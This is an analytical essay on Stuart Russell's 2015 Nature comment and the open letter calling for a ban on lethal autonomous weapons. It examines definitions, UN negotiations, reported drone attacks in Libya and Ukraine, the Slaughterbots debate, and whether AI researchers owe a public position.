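# Stuart Russell's 2015 call for AI researchers to take a stand on autonomous weapons

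## What Russell's comment and the open letter said

On 28 May 2015 the journal Nature published "Take a stand on AI weapons", a short comment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell argued that researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics are obliged to take a position, through their professional societies, on lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack human targets without further human intervention. On 28 July 2015 Russell and other researchers released an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, hosted the letter, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed it.

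In 2015, Russell argued that states should prohibit autonomous weapons and that researchers owe the public a stated position on them. A reader can accept either claim without the other. The comment is mostly about the researchers' duty, and the letter is almost entirely about the ban.

### Russell's route to Geneva

Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. The Bennett School's *Stuart Russell* page also lists fellowships of AAAI and ACM, two of the societies whose members the comment addressed. He had some experience of arms control from over a decade of work on verification for the nuclear test ban treaty, and he belonged to a regional committee of Human Rights Watch.

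In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2022 essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, Russell recalled a puzzling February 2013 email from Human Rights Watch. The organization asked for support for a new campaign against "killer robots" and warned that such machines might mistake children with toy guns for fighters. Russell replied that computer scientists could perhaps start with a professional code of conduct, with a rule such as "Do not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans."

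He told the story differently to the software company Zeta Alpha (2023). In that version, he took the claim that robots cannot tell civilians from combatants as something of an insult to his field, which could probably solve the problem. He wrote back that he disagreed with the campaign's arguments but favoured a ban anyway, because swarms of small, cheap weapons would amount to weapons of mass destruction. He may have been describing two different replies. The appeal to the profession and the worry about the number of weapons both reappear in the 2015 comment.

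The campaign's diplomatic target was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty under which states restrict particular weapons, blinding lasers among them. It had 121 parties in 2015 and works by consensus, so one determined state can block a decision. Its members held a first informal expert meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014 and a second on 13–17 April 2015, where Russell testified on the opening day. (In the comment he calls it the third major meeting.)

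Russell was asked to explain autonomy, judge whether the weapons were feasible and weigh their pros and cons. He explained autonomy with the example of a chess program, which people write and start but which chooses its own moves in positions nobody has seen before. The campaigners spoke of the weapons being 20 to 30 years away. Russell thought they were much closer; his robotics colleagues had told him "18 months, tops". Mark Gubrud, who attended for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a member of the campaign, reported in The New Atlantis (2015) that Russell dismissed the Terminator as slow and ineffective compared with what engineers could soon build, and that he urged delegates to ask where an arms race would end.

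Gubrud's organisation also asked Russell what the AI community's position was. He answered that the community was in the process of taking one and that its reputation was at risk if it stayed silent, according to *Report on Activities*, the campaign's record of the meeting (Wareham, 2015). The Nature comment appeared six weeks later.

### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

In his comment, Russell defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention, and calls them lethal when those targets include humans. The first part of this definition closely follows the US Defense Department's 2012 wording, which the department kept almost unchanged in 2023 (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

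A second term, meaningful human control, means the degree of human judgement over targeting and attack that most states say people must keep. The British group Article 36 presented the idea to the 2014 meeting, as it recounts in *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* (2015), and asked for such control over each attack. States have never agreed on what it requires. In April 2015 the French delegation called the term too vague, the Indian delegation said its doubts had deepened, and the US delegation preferred to talk about human judgement.

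The definitions are easier to assess on cases.

The central example in both texts is an armed quadcopter that searches a city for people matching a description and kills those it finds. A human may have written the description, but the machine picks the individuals. UN negotiators have since taken the same view. Under the *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the CCW's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator sets the parameters of the target. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained at a 2026 session that this covers systems that choose their own targets within a category set by humans.

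Russell's definition excludes cruise missiles, because a person chooses the target coordinates. That person needs good reason to think the target is legitimate and can face prosecution for getting it badly wrong. The definition also excludes remotely piloted drones, as long as the pilot makes all the targeting decisions, but a software update might turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one. Russell has since proposed that a treaty require a physical gap between a drone's onboard computer and its firing circuit.

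The definitions differ on anti-missile systems. Russell regards them as autonomous but not lethal, because they shoot at missiles. The UN draft is broader: it does not exclude a weapon just because it can be used only to damage objects, although states may still agree to exempt certain types. The International Committee of the Red Cross endorses the UN's characterisation in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), but makes a distinction much like Russell's among the weapons it covers. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. This distinction has limits, because an attack on a crewed tank targets an object but also kills the people inside.

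Software that proposes targets for a human to approve falls outside the definition, because a person makes the final selection. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor who helped launch the open letter, recommended such systems. He told Communications of the ACM (2015) that better target identification, with humans still deciding whether to fire, could prevent disasters like the one in 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Human approval doesn't guarantee meaningful control, though. If an operator approves every suggestion within seconds, the system still falls outside the definition, but the operator exercises little judgement. Russell told NPR (2015) how easily a weapon can cross the boundary, citing sentry guns in the Korean Demilitarized Zone that wait for human approval in one mode but can be switched to another in which they kill without it.

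Britain defined autonomy much more narrowly, applying the word only to machines able to understand "higher-level intent". In *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, Russell said this definition explained an otherwise baffling policy. The government could renounce autonomous weapons and still oppose a ban on them because, by its definition, it was giving up only weapons that might never exist.

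### The argument of the Nature comment

Russell opens by saying that his colleagues must decide whether to support or oppose the development of autonomous weapons, whose deployment he says is feasible "within years, not decades", in practice if not in law. He argues that researchers already had working platforms, perception, navigation, mapping, tactical decision-making and planning, and that somebody needed only to combine them. He suggests that self-driving car technology, joined to the kind of tactical control that DeepMind's DQN program had learned from video games, could support search-and-destroy missions in cities. The comment does not explain how to make the long step from Atari games to such missions. Russell's later essay supplies part of the missing reasoning by arguing that a self-driving car must almost never fail, whereas an army could be content with a weapon that works 80%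 of the time.

He then points to two programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Fast Lightweight Autonomy was meant to make tiny rotorcraft fly unaided and at speed through urban areas and inside buildings. Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment, or CODE, was meant to develop teams of aircraft that could carry out every step of a strike, from finding a target to assessing the damage, when jamming had cut them off from a human commander. Russell infers that the programmes foreshadow planned uses of lethal autonomous weapons, though he describes only flight and navigation for the rotorcraft project, with no weapon involved.

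The law comes next. Russell lists three tests that an attack must pass under international humanitarian law, the body of rules governing conduct in war:

- military necessity;
- discrimination between combatants and non-combatants;
- proportionality between the value of the objective and the likely harm to civilians.

He considers these subjective judgements that would be difficult or impossible for current AI to make. He has since distinguished between them, telling the Lords committee in 2023 that discrimination resembles things engineers already test for, while necessity and proportionality depend so heavily on the wider military situation that even designing a laboratory test for them would be hard.

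Russell reports that several states wanted an immediate ban, while Germany and Japan rejected letting machines decide to kill. He names the United States, Britain and Israel as the leaders in the technology and says they thought a treaty unnecessary because they already review new weapons for legality. Wareham's record broadly supports this account. Cuba, Ecuador, the Holy See and Pakistan repeated their support for a pre-emptive ban, and Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine joined them. Only the United States and Israel explicitly kept open the option of acquiring fully autonomous weapons. Canada, France, Japan and Britain said they had no plans to acquire such weapons, but none of the four backed a ban or any other new law.

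Russell probably overstates the agreement when he writes that almost all CCW parties accept the need for meaningful human control. Wareham, whose campaign had good reason to find agreement, counted 18 states expressing interest in the concept among the 32 that spoke in the opening debate, and the Chinese delegation warned against reading silence as support. When the parties met again that November, they agreed only to a third expert meeting, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and killer robots* (2015).

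After briefly surveying arguments on both sides, Russell calls the technology's probable endpoint the overriding concern. He expects physics to limit these weapons more than any weakness in their AI. A smaller flying robot is more agile and harder to hit. It has a shorter range and must still carry something lethal, but a one-gram shaped charge might be enough to pierce a skull (three grams in the 2022 essay). He therefore foresees the deployment of millions of these weapons, against which people would be "utterly defenceless". Most of the comment's case against the weapons depends on this forecast, which he derives from engineering constraints with no estimate of cost, date or possible countermeasures.

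Russell closes by writing that AI and robotics researchers must take a position, as physicists, chemists and biologists did on the weapons of their own fields. He asks their societies to hold debates at scientific meetings, have ethics committees study the arguments, publish position papers in society publications, and let members vote. He writes, "Doing nothing is a vote in favour of continued development and deployment." He has already made his own opinion of the weapons plain, but he does not tell the societies which way to vote.

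### From comment to open letter

Russell told Zeta Alpha that the Nature article "became" the letter. The letter, which the Future of Life Institute (2015) released, repeats the article's line about years, not decades, almost word for word, along with its exclusion of cruise missiles and piloted drones. It omits the DARPA programmes, the three legal tests, the positions of states and the demand on professional societies. The signatories instead address governments and ask for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

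The open letter limits its scope with the word "offensive", where Russell's comment used "lethal". The new word exempts anti-missile systems, but it might also exempt a Korean sentry gun, which defends a border and kills people. Nobody defined the term, and Walsh told Communications of the ACM that the imprecision was deliberate because it left diplomats room to negotiate what counts as autonomous.

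The open letter also differs from Russell's comment in its main argument, which is about who will own the weapons rather than what they will be able to do. If any major military power pushes ahead, the signatories write, an arms race is "virtually inevitable", and autonomous weapons will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap, mass-produced, and sooner or later in the hands of terrorists, dictators and warlords. They also argue, without citing a survey, that most AI researchers have no interest in building such weapons. These researchers, they say, do not want others to tarnish AI by doing so and provoke a public backlash that would curtail its benefits.

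The open letter committed its signatories to little. Russell said at the time that a signatory could argue for a ban and still work on AI weapons without contradiction, for instance to defend a country against an unprovoked AI attack.

Russell and Walsh presented the letter at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Buenos Aires on 28 July, though it was already public the day before. Walsh wrote in The Conversation that more than 1,000 researchers had signed by the launch. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed with 21 of his staff, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015). Other signatories included Barbara Grosz and Martha Pollack, both former presidents of AAAI, and Francesca Rossi, then president of IJCAI. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted 14 current and past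 presidents of AI and robotics organisations among the signatories. They signed as individuals, so their signatures show their own views and do not commit any society or its members.

Published signature totals often combine researchers with everyone else who signed, as does the running total on the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) page.

| Date of count | AI and robotics researchers | Other endorsers | Source |
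|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July 2015 | over 1,700 | over 11,000 | Tegmark |
| Undated early list | 2,981 | 17,190 | Future of Life Institute |
| 15 January 2016 | 3,037 | over 17,000 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
| Spring 2022 | 4,667 | nearly 27,000 | Issues in Science and Technology |
| Undated running total | not given separately | 34,378 signatures in all | Future of Life Institute |

Wherever the two groups are separate, researchers make up roughly one signatory in seven.

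Newspapers were more interested in the other six. Headlines led with the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, as in *Elon Musk joins the call for a ban on autonomous weapons* (Huddleston, 2015), and *No sci-fi joke* (2015), from the news agency AFP, attributed the letter to "around 1,000 technology chiefs". *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (Pattillo, 2015) listed 1,821 articles for the campaign, 594 of them in English. That total overstates the coverage, because it includes many reprints of agency stories and some notices of a Hawking question-and-answer session that were published days before the letter. Still, the coverage reached dozens of languages, and not all of it was favourable. The Conversation, Defense One and IEEE Spectrum ran pieces for and against a ban, and AFP quoted a dissenter from the conference's host city, Ricardo Rodriguez, a researcher at the University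 of Buenos Aires, who said that "we are far from making killer military robots".

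## Whether autonomous weapons should be banned

Between them, Russell's comment and the open letter make a case for a ban that runs as follows:

1. Engineers will be able to build lethal autonomous weapons within years.
2. If one major military power builds them, its rivals will too, and an arms race begins.
3. The race ends in weapons so cheap and plentiful that a handful of people can kill on a vast scale.
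4. A treaty can prevent this.
5. States should therefore ban the weapons.

None of these steps depends on machines being bad at telling soldiers from civilians. A weapon that recognises people reliably would be more useful to a mass murderer than one that doesn't. Critics who expect robots to spare civilians are pointing to a possible drawback of the ban, which even someone who accepts every premise has to weigh.

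### The record since 2015

Russell told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in 2023 that most AI researchers were surprised at how slowly autonomous weapons had arrived, given that the Manhattan Project took about two years to get from poorly understood physics to a bomb. He attributed the delay partly to policymakers' fear of breaking the laws of war. The most talented researchers were also reluctant to write algorithms that decide to kill, and they could earn far more in civilian work.

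The first widely reported case was in Libya. In 2017 a Turkish manufacturer with government ties unveiled the Kargu, a drone whose current version is the size of a dinner plate and carries three pounds of explosive. Russell writes in Issues in Science and Technology that Kargus autonomously attacked retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, citing a 2021 UN report. The phrase he quotes from it, "hunted down and remotely engaged", could equally describe a piloted attack. At a CCW meeting in 2023 the Turkish ambassador denied that the Kargu had ever been autonomous, but Russell had kept copies of the original advertisements, which promised autonomous hits on human targets using face recognition. Those advertisements are evidence of what the maker claimed the drone could do, but they don't establish what it did in Libya. The Libyan case remains an allegation because, as Longreads points out, it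 is hard to prove that no human was in the loop somewhere.

In Ukraine the confirmed uses are more limited. McAuliffe (2026) reports in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that both armies have fielded drones that use AI to navigate, recognise targets and steer towards them. If a pilot picks the target and the software only completes the approach, the drone does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon.

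The best-documented attack in which a machine chose the target killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. The New York Times reported it in August in an article reprinted as Kramer (2026), *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Russian operators sent the drone towards a particular petrol station, according to a summary in The Insider. On the last stretch, its software, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, selected a target by itself. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby.

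Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computer and unencrypted object-recognition software in the wreckage. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), they also studied wrecks from several other attacks before concluding that Russia lets AI pick the final target. Ukraine has an interest in that conclusion, but unencrypted software is much better evidence than anyone has produced for Libya. Even so, the drone was not clearly a *lethal* autonomous weapon in Russell's sense. Its operators chose the petrol station, its software was looking for tanks, and three people died because the drone missed.

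A Ukrainian test fits the definition better, but the evidence for it is weaker. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist about quadcopters that flew to a sector of the front, switched into a "Terminator mode" and attacked whatever they found there. Nobody had a video feed, according to *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and it is an inference that the quadcopters killed them. Company representatives at the same event said that the Ukrainian government bans AI from the final stage of an interception. That is hard to reconcile with Charter 97's *NYT: AI Enters The Battlefield In Ukraine* (2026), which describes a growing number of drones at the front that can finish an attack without a human.

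Other reports are harder to classify. Firstpost's *Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how to attack Russian military* (2025) describes the first use of AI swarms in combat, but a swarm can decide when and how to strike even if a person has chosen the target. In Gaza, the Israeli army has reportedly used a data system called Lavender, with little human oversight, to identify people as targets from their patterns of behaviour, but Lavender does not carry out the attacks.

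McAuliffe wrote in September 2026 that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, though she thought there could plausibly be hundreds or thousands of them within a few years. Russell's estimate of "years, not decades" has held up. The first autonomous attack came five years after his comment, or somewhat later if Libya is not counted. That was well after the 18 months his colleagues had estimated and well before the campaigners' estimate of 20 years.

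### Rivals and the arms race

Few critics deny that states will race to build these weapons, but they treat the race as a reason not to sign anything. Sam Wallace, replying to the open letter in 2015, called a ban unrealistic and said it would harm national security. Jai Galliott, a robotics researcher who had once supported the campaign against killer robots, wrote in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (2015) that "bad guys" ignore the rules, and offered the victims of recently laid landmines as proof.

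Russell thinks much of this reasoning commits what he calls the sole-ownership fallacy, the assumption that only one's own side and its allies will have the weapons. Autonomous weapons keep soldiers safe only as long as the enemy has none. He told the Lords committee that piloted drones in Ukraine were already dropping grenades into trenches and directing artillery, and were probably raising casualties among soldiers. He also used the national security argument against Britain, saying that if autonomous weapons can decide a war, a government that renounces them while opposing a treaty is insisting that its enemies be free to use them.

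That answers Britain's objection better than Wallace's, because a country that expects its rivals to cheat gains little when they sign a ban. Russell had hoped in 2015 that an appeal to self-interest would succeed where appeals to morality had failed. He recalls that his presentation in Geneva made him popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela but unpopular with the Americans and the British, who he suspects wanted to keep their military lead.

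The race between Russia and Ukraine began without a peacetime decision by a major power. Drone pilots depend on radio links, each side jams the other's, and a drone that can finish its attack alone is harder to stop. This gives armies a reason to adopt autonomy one function at a time, without ever deciding to build the weapon the open letter describes.

### A million drones in a container

Russell calls autonomous weapons scalable because one person or a small group could launch as many as they could afford. Remotely piloted drones need pilots, so the number of people available limits the size of an attack.

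By Russell's figures, a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, could kill a person at close range, and a shipping container could hold a million of them. He told the Lords that each might cost as little as a landmine, about £6, so a million might cost £6 million. The attackers could choose victims by age, sex or ethnicity, and would leave no radioactive crater. There would also be no obvious threshold to stop at, since a conflict could grow gradually from ten deaths to a hundred thousand.

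Russell himself calls the container a "speculative scenario". The sizes are consistent, since a forty-foot container has a volume of about 67 cubic metres. That allows each of a million weapons 67 cubic centimetres, roughly a cube with four-centimetre sides, with no room for packaging. It is less clear whether something so small could carry the charge, fly a useful distance and recognise a person. A contributor to Lawfare sketched a design and concluded that the computer, motion sensors and communications would fit into a package the size of a sugar cube, with two phone cameras alongside. The price is more doubtful. A sceptical commenter on *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* assumes $500 a drone, at which the container would cost $500 million. The same commenter adds that anyone who only wants to kill civilians has cheaper means, such as rifles, trucks and attacks on water supplies.

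In 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute turned the scenario into a short film, *Slaughterbots*, and showed it at the CCW that November. In the film, an arms company's chief executive demonstrates a tiny quadcopter on stage, and unknown attackers then use such drones to kill members of the US Congress and university students. Many of Russell's colleagues thought the sales pitch was real. The Russian ambassador angrily asked him why they were discussing science fiction.

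Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, thought the film good propaganda and a poor argument. He published his critique in IEEE Spectrum, and his own think tank, the Center for a New American Security, carries the opening as CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). Scharre accepted that the technology existed. What he rejected were the film's assumptions about people and institutions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes:

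- governments would mass-produce micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction;
- there would be no effective defence;
- governments could not keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists could carry out large coordinated attacks.

He wrote that something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the drones in the film.

Russell, Tegmark and their colleagues Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn answered Scharre point by point. In his last reply, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (CNAS, 2018), Scharre observed that people can agree on what is technically feasible and still disagree about what will happen, because that depends so much on politics and institutions. Armed groups had recently attacked a Russian air base in Syria with 13 homemade drones and a Saudi-flagged tanker with three remote-controlled boats. Scharre expected more such attacks, larger and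 more autonomous, but thought these groups were unlikely to carry out attacks on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction.

The war in Ukraine has since tested Scharre's argument that chicken wire can stop small drones. A photograph published by Tu.no shows a piloted Russian drone caught in a net above a road in the town of Druzhkivka. Another, in Firstpost, shows netting on the front of a nursery in the Russian city of Belgorod. Scharre was right that cheap barriers work, but somebody has to hang them over every road and nursery that an enemy might attack. He has also been right so far about terrorists, none of whom has carried out anything like the attacks in the film. Three years after the film's release, a commenter on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* remarked that nobody seemed to be openly developing such drones, and took this as a sign that they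 were neither easy to make nor very useful.

Choussat (2026) argues that most of the parts now exist, including fist-sized airframes and semi-autonomous weapons such as the Russian V2U. Scharre never disputed this, but Russell's forecast of mass killing still lacks evidence that a government would make these weapons by the million, or that a small group could obtain them if it did.

### Robots that might spare civilians

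Two days after the open letter's release, Ackerman (2015), a robotics journalist at IEEE Spectrum, argued against it in *We should not ban 'Killer Robots,' and here's why*. He thought armed robots were unavoidable and wanted engineers to make them ethical. He wrote that soldiers follow rules of engagement and that a robot's sensors could check many of them, such as whether the target has a weapon, is pointing it at you, or has fired it. He compared the robots to self-driving cars, which need only be somewhat safer than human drivers to be worth having. He suggested that if armed robots could reduce casualties, people might be obliged to develop them.

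Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who had worked on the question for almost a decade, made a more careful case against a ban. Arkin (2015), the counterpoint to *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, starts from the atrocities that human soldiers regularly commit. He argues that robots can hold fire when unsure of a target because they need not protect themselves. They also feel no anger, and they may avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency to see what one expects, which he says contributed to the Vincennes disaster. In IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, he adds that if robots come to obey the laws of war better than people, there may be a moral imperative to use them.

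Arkin is much closer to the signatories than his side of the debate suggests. He supports a moratorium on developing and deploying the weapons until researchers know whether the humanitarian benefit is real. Even then, he would limit them to narrow missions, such as clearing rooms or guarding a perimeter, alongside soldiers and in wars between states with few civilians present. He also concedes that robots cannot yet recognise people who have surrendered or are too wounded to fight, a problem that Ackerman's checklist does not cover.

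Both men compare a robot with an unaided soldier. Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn't Ban Killer Robots* replies that the software used to identify civilians for a robot could do the same for a soldier. Walsh also recommended giving people this kind of help, citing the Vincennes as an example. The benefit of autonomy alone is therefore smaller than the benefit of good recognition software.

Russell objects that the humanitarian argument assumes armies will use autonomous weapons much as they use piloted drones. If more parties use autonomous weapons, more often and against different targets, civilian deaths could rise even as each weapon becomes more accurate. The drone in Zaporizhzhia was very different from Arkin's cautious robot. It flew into a city and was built to explode, so it had little opportunity to hold fire.

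### Whether a treaty could hold

Ackerman also argues that a ban cannot work. Companies want quadcopters with longer endurance, bigger payloads and more autonomy for delivering parcels, and armies want the same qualities. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who sympathised with the ban, had a similar worry. In Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*, he said that it is a "short hop" from innocent research to a weapon.

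Russell answers that a treaty would regulate the physical weapons, not the software, which he accepts will spread. He wants to prevent mass production, which is difficult to hide. Inspectors could watch for civilian parts being diverted to weapons, as they do with chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and could check that a factory's output of piloted drones roughly matched the number of piloting stations. The terrorist group ISIS might still convert a few civilian drones, but he sees no advantage in making those autonomous, because he thinks human pilots do better at small scale.

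Jamming has weakened that last point, since even a single drone may now benefit from autonomy. The Nvidia computer in Zaporizhzhia also poses a problem for inspectors. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). If such a small, ordinary part can make a piloted drone autonomous, inspectors who count drones at the factory will not know which kind they are counting. Russell's proposed gap between computer and firing circuit would help only if manufacturers built it in and users left it in place.

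In The Conversation, Walsh disputed Galliott's claim that UN bans are "virtually useless". He pointed out that states had destroyed 46 million anti-personnel mines since banning them, and that blinding lasers, which China and the United States had both developed before the ban, were absent from every battlefield. He argued that the stigma limits the weapons' use even where states break a ban or refuse to join it.

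Russell, Tegmark and Walsh also invoked biological weapons, the precedent Russell relies on most. In 1966 American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson that such weapons, once perfected, would become cheap and widespread. President Nixon came to believe that they would reduce American security and gave them up unilaterally in 1969, and Britain helped to start the negotiations that led to the Biological Weapons Convention. The parallel with small anti-personnel drones is close, because both could let weak actors kill on a large scale, but it is imperfect. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly built up a huge biological programme. Nixon also gave up weapons that his army had little use for, whereas Russia and Ukraine are adding autonomy to drones they depend on every day.

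The drafters also have to say which weapons the ban covers. Galliott noted that the Australian navy's close-in guns, which can detect, assess and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves, already fit the letter's description. Walsh replied that those guns are defensive and that the signatories did not object to defensive weapons. But in the same article he cited the Korean sentry gun, which defends a border, as proof that robots can kill without human intervention. If the ban covers that gun, it cannot exempt all defensive weapons.

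Galliott gives a better explanation of why nobody objects to the naval guns. They fire far out at sea, at fast objects descending on a ship, where there are almost no civilians to hit. His explanation depends on the target and the surroundings, and so does Russell's distinction between weapons that target people and weapons that target missiles. The term "offensive" is much less useful for deciding which weapons to ban, because an army repelling an invasion can call nearly all its weapons defensive, including quadcopters that hunt enemy soldiers in a "Terminator mode".

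### Russell's second thoughts

By 2022 Russell had decided that the campaign's emphasis on accidental targeting, with examples such as children with toy guns, was "a strategic mistake". He wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that both sides had argued too much about accuracy and too little about how the weapons would affect the balance of power and personal security. The emphasis also gave opponents an easy reply, since recognition software keeps improving.

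A year later, Russell told the Lords that American policymakers were holding back largely because a 2013 UN report had warned that the weapons might fail to tell civilians from combatants. A commander who launches a weapon known to be indiscriminate cannot claim to have made an honest mistake. By Russell's own account, then, the argument he regrets had helped to delay the weapons. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia also show that accidents are still an important issue.

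He has also considered a narrower ban. In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston. After some time without progress, they began to discuss requiring a minimum weight and explosive payload, which would ban only small anti-personnel weapons. Their precedent was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. States still observe it, at least approximately. Such a limit could eliminate swarms as weapons of mass destruction while letting the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft.

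Russell considers a partial ban better than nothing but far from ideal. States would in effect have accepted that machines may decide whom to kill. Manufacturers would press for ever smaller weapons, and a black market would probably appear. He thinks the bans on chemical and biological weapons have worked partly because they are morally simple. Even so, in 2023 he told the House of Lords that there was no good case for lethal anti-personnel weapons, but that larger weapons such as submarines raised different questions because there are few civilians underwater.

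A minimum legal size for autonomous weapons would suit Russell's argument about scalability, since only small, cheap weapons fit a million to a container. It would do less about the weapons already in use. The Kargu, for example, carries three pounds of explosive and would remain legal if negotiators copied the 400-gram figure from 1868.

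## Whether researchers owe a public position

Russell's claim that AI researchers have a duty to take a public position on autonomous weapons needs an argument separate from the case for a ban. A computer scientist can want a ban and still think that computing societies should keep out of the subject, while another who opposes a ban can want the societies to oppose it too.

The least controversial thing researchers can do about a weapon is explain the facts, as Russell did for the delegates in Geneva. They can also refuse to work on it, or sign a letter in their own names, as thousands did in July 2015. In his Nature comment, Russell goes further and argues that a professional society should adopt a position on behalf of its members, including those who would never have signed such a letter.

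Nature printed Russell's comment beside three others. In one, the roboticist Sabine Hauert complained that some colleagues, irritated by hyped headlines, had stopped talking to journalists and the public. She wanted them to start again and correct the hype themselves, with training and support from their institutions. A researcher can do this alone, without voting or settling any question of policy. But delegates who learn from an expert that a quadcopter can find and kill people still have to decide whether to ban it, and Russell thinks researchers should help with that decision too.

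Hauert's standard applies to campaigners as well as headline writers. In *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*, Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018) object that the phrase "killer robot" suggests a machine that intends to kill, and point out that nobody speaks of a "killer missile".

### Why the duty would fall on researchers

Russell asserts the duty to take a public position more than he argues for it. He cites the example of other sciences and warns that doing nothing is a vote for the weapons, but he doesn't explain why AI researchers in particular are obliged to speak. The most likely reasons are that they understand the technology better than diplomats do and that their work makes the weapons possible.

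Seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory gave the classic version of the argument from knowledge. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) advised the US Secretary of War on the atomic bomb a month before its first test. They admitted in the preamble that they did "not presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy, but spoke anyway because they were "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which others were unaware.

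That reasoning was strong in 1945 because the project was secret, so almost nobody else could give the warning if the scientists kept quiet. Autonomous weapons were not secret in 2015. Campaigners had been warning about them for two years, and states had already met twice to discuss them. Researchers could still correct mistakes, such as the campaigners' timetable, but that is the duty Hauert describes.

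The argument from causal responsibility suits Russell better. He acknowledges in Issues in Science and Technology that some researchers protest that they do not control how others use their inventions. Someone who publishes a slightly better way of recognising objects in video does have little influence over drones, and a rival would probably have published it soon afterwards. But the field as a whole has had more influence, because without decades of civilian research nobody could have put object-recognition software on the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia. If the responsibility is collective, it makes sense for Russell to address researchers as a group.

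It is less clear that the body should respond with a statement about treaties. People whose work contributes to harm might instead owe safeguards, or a refusal to continue that work. Russell's first idea, in 2013, was a code of conduct for computer scientists. He also cites doctors' stand on executions, which is closer to a code of conduct than to a policy position, because the American Medical Association forbids doctors to take part in executions but lets them form their own opinions of capital punishment.

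Refusing is costly for the person who does it. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, argue that researchers who resist military work lose resources and damage their careers, while less scrupulous competitors take the grants. They illustrate this with a toy model in which each institution chooses a level of restraint, r, between 0 and 1, and receives

β(1 − r)r̄ + γr − κr²

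Here r̄ is the average restraint of an institution's competitors, β the advantage of taking military money, γ the prestige that restraint brings and κ the cost of restraint. Because r̄ multiplies the first term, military money is worth more to an institution when its competitors turn it down. If all institutions respond alike, they settle at r = γ/(2κ + β). With the paper's default values (β = 0.8, γ = 0.3, κ = 0.6), r is 0.15, which is very little restraint.

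The model's values are invented, so it illustrates how restraint could unravel but is not evidence that it does. Sahoo and colleagues want institutions to have a protected veto over the transfer and deployment of risky research. Their model assumes that the veto works, because it sets restraint equal to whatever level the veto enforces. A society's public position would be much weaker than a veto, but it might make refusal easier, since a researcher who turned down a contract could cite it.

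### When silence counts as support

Whether an abstention helps one side depends on the voting rule. Abstaining counts against a motion that needs the support of half of all members, but has no direct effect on one that needs only a majority of those who vote. A computing society has no vote in the CCW, so its silence helps the weapons' makers only to the extent that a statement would have made restrictions more likely. Russell does not estimate how much difference a statement would make.

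Russell is right that development would continue if nobody acted, because no treaty banned autonomous weapons in 2015 and the technology was advancing. But computing societies are silent about most wars and weapons, and few people would count that silence as a vote for all of them. Russell's warning about silence adds urgency, but to single out autonomous weapons he still has to rely on researchers' special knowledge and their part in making the weapons possible.

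At the April 2015 meeting, Gubrud's organisation asked Russell for the AI community's position, which made continued silence harder to excuse. Delegates could reasonably have taken that silence for indifference or, equally, for disagreement among researchers. A professional society can clear this up without choosing a side by holding a debate, polling its members and publishing the result, even if they are evenly split. Russell asks for debates and a vote, so he might accept this as a partial answer. His argument supports deliberating in public more strongly than it supports reaching a verdict.

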